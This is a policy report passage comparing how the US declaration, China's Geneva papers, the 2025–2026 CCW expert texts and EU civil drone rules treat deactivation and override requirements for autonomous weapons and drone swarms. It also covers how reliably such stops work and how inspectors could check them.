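The United States included the idea in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. In the first version, states were to design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate it. By November 2023, when other governments joined, the wording had changed to say that states should have appropriate safeguards against failures, with deactivation as one example of a response. A state could follow the later version by using a different safeguard and having no off switch. The declaration isn't legally binding.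 More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

### China's unstoppable weapon

China's 2018 paper for the Geneva talks listed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons. One was "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. In 2022 China used the same five features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it wanted states to prohibit.

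The usual reading is that a weapon must have all five, so very few weapons qualify. An attack drone like the ones Russia launched at Zaporizhzhia, with a camera, no radio and software that picks out fuel tanks or vehicles, probably would not.

| China's condition | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| It carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Arguable, since people choose the area and launch the drone |
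| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes |
| It kills regardless of conditions, situation and target | No, it looks for particular kinds of object |
| It learns in use and exceeds what people expected of it | No, its training ends before the flight |

Probably no army would want a weapon that met all five conditions, because a drone that kills regardless of the target might attack the army's own troops. A manufacturer could also keep a weapon from meeting all five by adding a radio receiver for stop commands, even if jamming would block those commands on most missions.

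The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which may have a high degree of autonomy but which people must always control and be able to suspend at any time. Taken literally, "at any time" is stricter than anything in the American directive, because no drone can meet that requirement while being jammed. The drone in the table therefore fits neither the "acceptable" nor the "unacceptable" category, and neither do most of the weapons this report's kind of override is meant for. China hasn't explained what should happen to them.

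### The draft text in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement.

Under the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner", that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both. Another clause called for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

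The words "and/or" matter for drones with no link, because "or" lets an army send out drones that nobody can call back, as long as they carry a timer. "And" would require every drone to have both a way to receive a stop command and a mechanism on board. "Timely" is also vague and could mean ten seconds or ten minutes. The draft used "should" for this clause, but it flatly prohibited the use of weapons whose effects soldiers can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A swarm that nobody can stop might break that prohibition in a city but comply with it over an empty stretch of sea.

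Deactivation was still in the draft on 1 September 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. By then the main dispute was over how long human control has to last. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said that in air defence, for example, threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Israel also didn't want wording that suggested ongoing control, and argued that people can exercise judgement through weapon design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

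Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring a human decision for every shot, but a weaker one against requiring an override. An air defence system may fire faster than a person can react, but someone can still switch it off after the first wrong shot, before it fires the next.

In the same debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position on control. Its delegate said that the law of war doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. The ICRC considered all the measures in the draft a mandatory minimum, and pointed out that they contain no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. Canada replied that the measures should depend on the context and that states did not have to apply all of them together. If Canada is right, a state could limit the area of an attack and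 leave out deactivation.

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked for timely intervention and deactivation as part of a larger set of limits on autonomous weapons. It also wants a ban on unpredictable ones. In its working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026) adds a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under that rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack a petrol station, even one that an army was using for fuel.

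### What the experts agreed in September

The report is officially dated 4 September, although the meeting ended early on the 5th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development.

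Those deletions matter for an override because designers have to build it in from the start, and a reliability requirement would have been the natural place for a figure. Human Rights Watch doesn't list deactivation among the deletions, so it probably survived in some form. But the whole text is non-binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

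The definition of an autonomous weapon may also leave out many swarms. The chairman explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a class, such as "tanks", is autonomous. But the definition treats a "specific group of targets" differently, and his example was a particular formation that soldiers had identified, according to a United Nations transcript. Suppose an operator marks a column of eight vehicles and a swarm divides them among its drones. Because the operator picked the group, the swarm may fall outside the definition and its safeguards, even though no person decided which drone would attack which vehicle. The same probably applies to drones that lock on to a target their pilot has chosen.

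Türkiye agreed to join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct control. A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how. Under that approach, a state could decide that choosing a target area before launch is enough control.

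### The November conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

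The conference ran through the night and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has two years to do so and to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee, where 163 states had called for negotiations in October.

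Those states could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008 after failing to agree within it, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Such a treaty could contain a strict rule on overrides, because no single state could veto it. But it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia, whose drones are among those that most need such a rule, would probably stay out.

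### What civil drones have to do

European rules for some civil drones are much more definite. Under EU Delegated Regulation 2019/945, a manufacturer can sell a drone in class C6 only if the pilot has a way to end its flight. Such drones weigh less than 25 kilograms and may fly out of their pilot's sight over a closed-off area in thinly populated country. The regulation requires the following of the stop:

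- It must be reliable and predictable.
- It must be independent of the automatic flight controls and of the system that keeps the drone inside its programmed boundary.
- It must force the drone down and prevent it from flying on sideways under power.

This is a hard kill with its own path, much like the US Army Research Laboratory's relay. The drone also needs a predictable way to restore a lost link or end the flight with less danger to others, so the rule still applies when the drone is jammed.

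"Reliable" has no numerical definition here, but European guidance for other flights has used one. Under the 2019 edition of SORA, a method for assessing the risk of drone flights, certain drones flying near crowds should leave their planned airspace less than once in 10,000 flight hours. If 100 drones each just met that limit and strayed independently, at least one would leave the area in about 1% of one-hour swarm flights.

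EU aviation law may require a civilian drone, such as one surveying a closed-off quarry, to have an independent way to end its flight. The law doesn't apply to military aircraft, so it doesn't require this of a European army's armed drones. Armies may want the exemption because an enemy could attack the shutdown system, but that risk is a better reason to protect the system than to leave it out.

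### Comparing the demands

| Text | Is it binding? | What it demands | A drone with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | On the US armed forces | Break off or ask the operator if the attack can't stay within its limits | Must break off by itself |
| "Governable" principle | As Pentagon policy | Ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways | An automatic shutdown probably counts |
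| Political Declaration | No | Safeguards, with deactivation as an example | Left open |
| China's 2022 paper | No | People can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | Not acceptable, but rarely "unacceptable" |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | No | Timely deactivation and/or a mechanism on board | A mechanism on board is enough |
| EU rule for class C6 | On makers of civil drones | An independent way to end the flight | Must restore the link or end the flight |

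None of these texts states how often a stop has to work. The American test-range standard requires a reliability of 0.999, but it protects people around a test range and doesn't apply in war. The rules for scattered mines allow one in ten to fail to self-destruct. That rate would be far too high for a stop command, because an average of ten drones in a swarm of 100 would keep attacking.

Militaries mostly check their own weapons. Pentagon officials review American weapons. The Geneva draft asks states to review the legality of their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and encourages them to share experience, but it doesn't provide for outside inspectors. In Europe, manufacturers of civil drones must document that a model meets the rules before they sell it, and national authorities can take it off the market.

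An inspector could test a military override without learning much about the weapon. If 59 drones in a row obeyed a stop command on the ground, the inspector could be 95% confident that the override works at least 95% of the time under those conditions. Reliability of 95% is far too low for a large swarm, but the inspector would find out if the claimed override didn't exist.

The army could still load different software the day after a test, so inspectors would need to compare the program on drones in service with the one they tested. Türkiye has said on record that the Geneva text must not require states to share source code. A fingerprint of the program, like those drones can use to check one another, would let inspectors make the comparison without seeing the code, but they would still have to trust the chip that produced the fingerprint.
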